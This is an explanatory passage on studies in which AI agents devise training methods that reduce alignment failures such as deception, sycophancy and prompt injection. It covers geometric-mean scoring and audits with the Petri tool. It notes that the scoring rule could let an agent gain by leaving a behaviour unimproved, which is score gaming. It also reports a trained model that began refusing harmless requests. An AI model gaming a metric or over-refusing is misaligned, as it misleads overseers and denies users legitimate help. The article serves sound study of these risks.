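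Anthropic also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. The agents' figure uses the best of more than 150 attempts in each run, whereas the human figure is the average of six untested ideas. Anthropic states that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that this proposal closed about 68% of the gap (82/1.2, computed here). Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as direct, since people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. They also note that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards.

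### Why one benchmark can take the total to zero

The geometric mean of n fractions is the nth root of their product:

total = (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

If any fraction is 0, the product and the total are also 0, however large the other fractions are. In this study, a negative fraction also makes the total 0. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0. Chen and colleagues chose this rule so that agents could not do well by improving results on only some benchmarks.

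One of their experiments shows what the rule prevents. A team of agents working on prompt injection saw its score on only one of the three benchmarks that normally make up the overall score. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the other two. The ordinary average of the three is 20% (computed here), which looks like modest progress, but the method gets no credit under the geometric mean.

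Under this rule, small differences near the baseline can change the total a lot. On a 200-question benchmark where the untrained model scores 50%, one more correct answer closes 1% of the gap. If the other two fractions are both 0.9, that answer raises the total from 0 to 0.20 (computed here). A method can therefore help a great deal on most benchmarks and still receive a total of zero.

The lowest fraction also strongly affects totals above zero. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap on a benchmark about feedback and 33.3% on one about social sycophancy. Its total was 26.4%, which implies that it closed about 8% of the gap on the remaining benchmark. The ordinary average of the three fractions would have been 36% (the 8% and 36% figures are computed here).

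The plain geometric mean did not work when Chen and colleagues moved to larger models and scored ten kinds of behaviour at once. The untrained models were already close to the safe end on most of them, so a single one that failed to improve could wipe out the whole score. They switched to a version that averages only the behaviours that improved and multiplies the result by their share of the ten:

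total = (number improved / 10) × geometric mean of the improved fractions

If nine behaviours improve by 0.30 and the tenth does not change, the score is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27. If the tenth improves by 0.01, it enters the geometric mean and the score falls to 0.21 (computed here). In this example, improving the tenth behaviour by less than about 0.10 lowers the score, so an agent could score higher by leaving it unchanged.

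### Whether a higher fraction meant a safer model

All the percentages in the table come from benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. They also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds adversarial conversations with the model under test and a judge rates its worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The agents' methods improved on the untrained model in almost every comparison.

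For two of the failures, the researchers also ran Petri on lower-ranked methods to see whether a higher fraction went with a safer rating.

| Method's place in the ranking by fraction | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The ratings improved greatly up to the middle of the ranking and hardly at all after that. On deception, a method with a fraction slightly above zero made the model significantly worse than no training. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the benefit levels off or only grows more slowly. Even so, the table gives little reason to care about the last few points when maximizing the fraction.

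The fraction also doesn't measure whether a method harms the model's other abilities. The check on general ability rejected a method only if its confidence interval on a test fell entirely below the untrained model's, so a method could pass despite a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes general ability as "largely" preserved, which fits these results better.

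The drawback is easier to see in one of the runs on ten behaviours, which used a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest total was 48%, but the researchers rejected that method because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The best method they accepted reached 21.6%. A perfect safety score therefore describes an ideal model poorly unless other tests limit how the model may reach it.

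*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the broader objection that researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they work on substitutes such as honesty tests, and misjudging what those results imply can produce systematic errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues accept that their benchmarks and audits are only substitutes for behaviour in real use, and they limit their conclusion to failures that researchers can already measure.

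### Two fractions on different scales

The April result of 0.97 does not show more progress than the August result of 0.82 for deception, because the two fractions measure different gaps. The April figure is a share of the distance from a weak supervisor to a strong model trained on correct labels, while the August figure combines shares of the distance from a model's own earlier scores to perfect scores.

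To put the April result on a scale that ends at a perfect score, multiply it by the share of that longer distance that the trained ceiling covers:

R (perfect score) = PGR × (C − F) / (1 − F)

With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, a PGR of 0.97 converts to 0.97 × 0.20/0.40 = 0.49. The ceiling would have to be about 94% for the converted value to reach 0.82 (both computed here). Even then, the floors would differ, because the floor for PGR is another model's score and the floor for the 0.82 is the same model's score before training.

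Anthropic used both kinds of reference in a final experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of its more than 50 attempts, as scored with Petri, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score across the ten behaviours, and the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. With the released model as the ceiling, the fraction is about 0.90 (65/72, computed here). This is approximate because both totals are averages over ten behaviours.

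Neither study measured human judges, so neither tested whether the agents' methods would help a person judge an answer. The April study used a small language model in place of the human supervisor, and the August study used fixed rules and language models to score the behaviour. The people in both studies were researchers proposing or tuning training methods.
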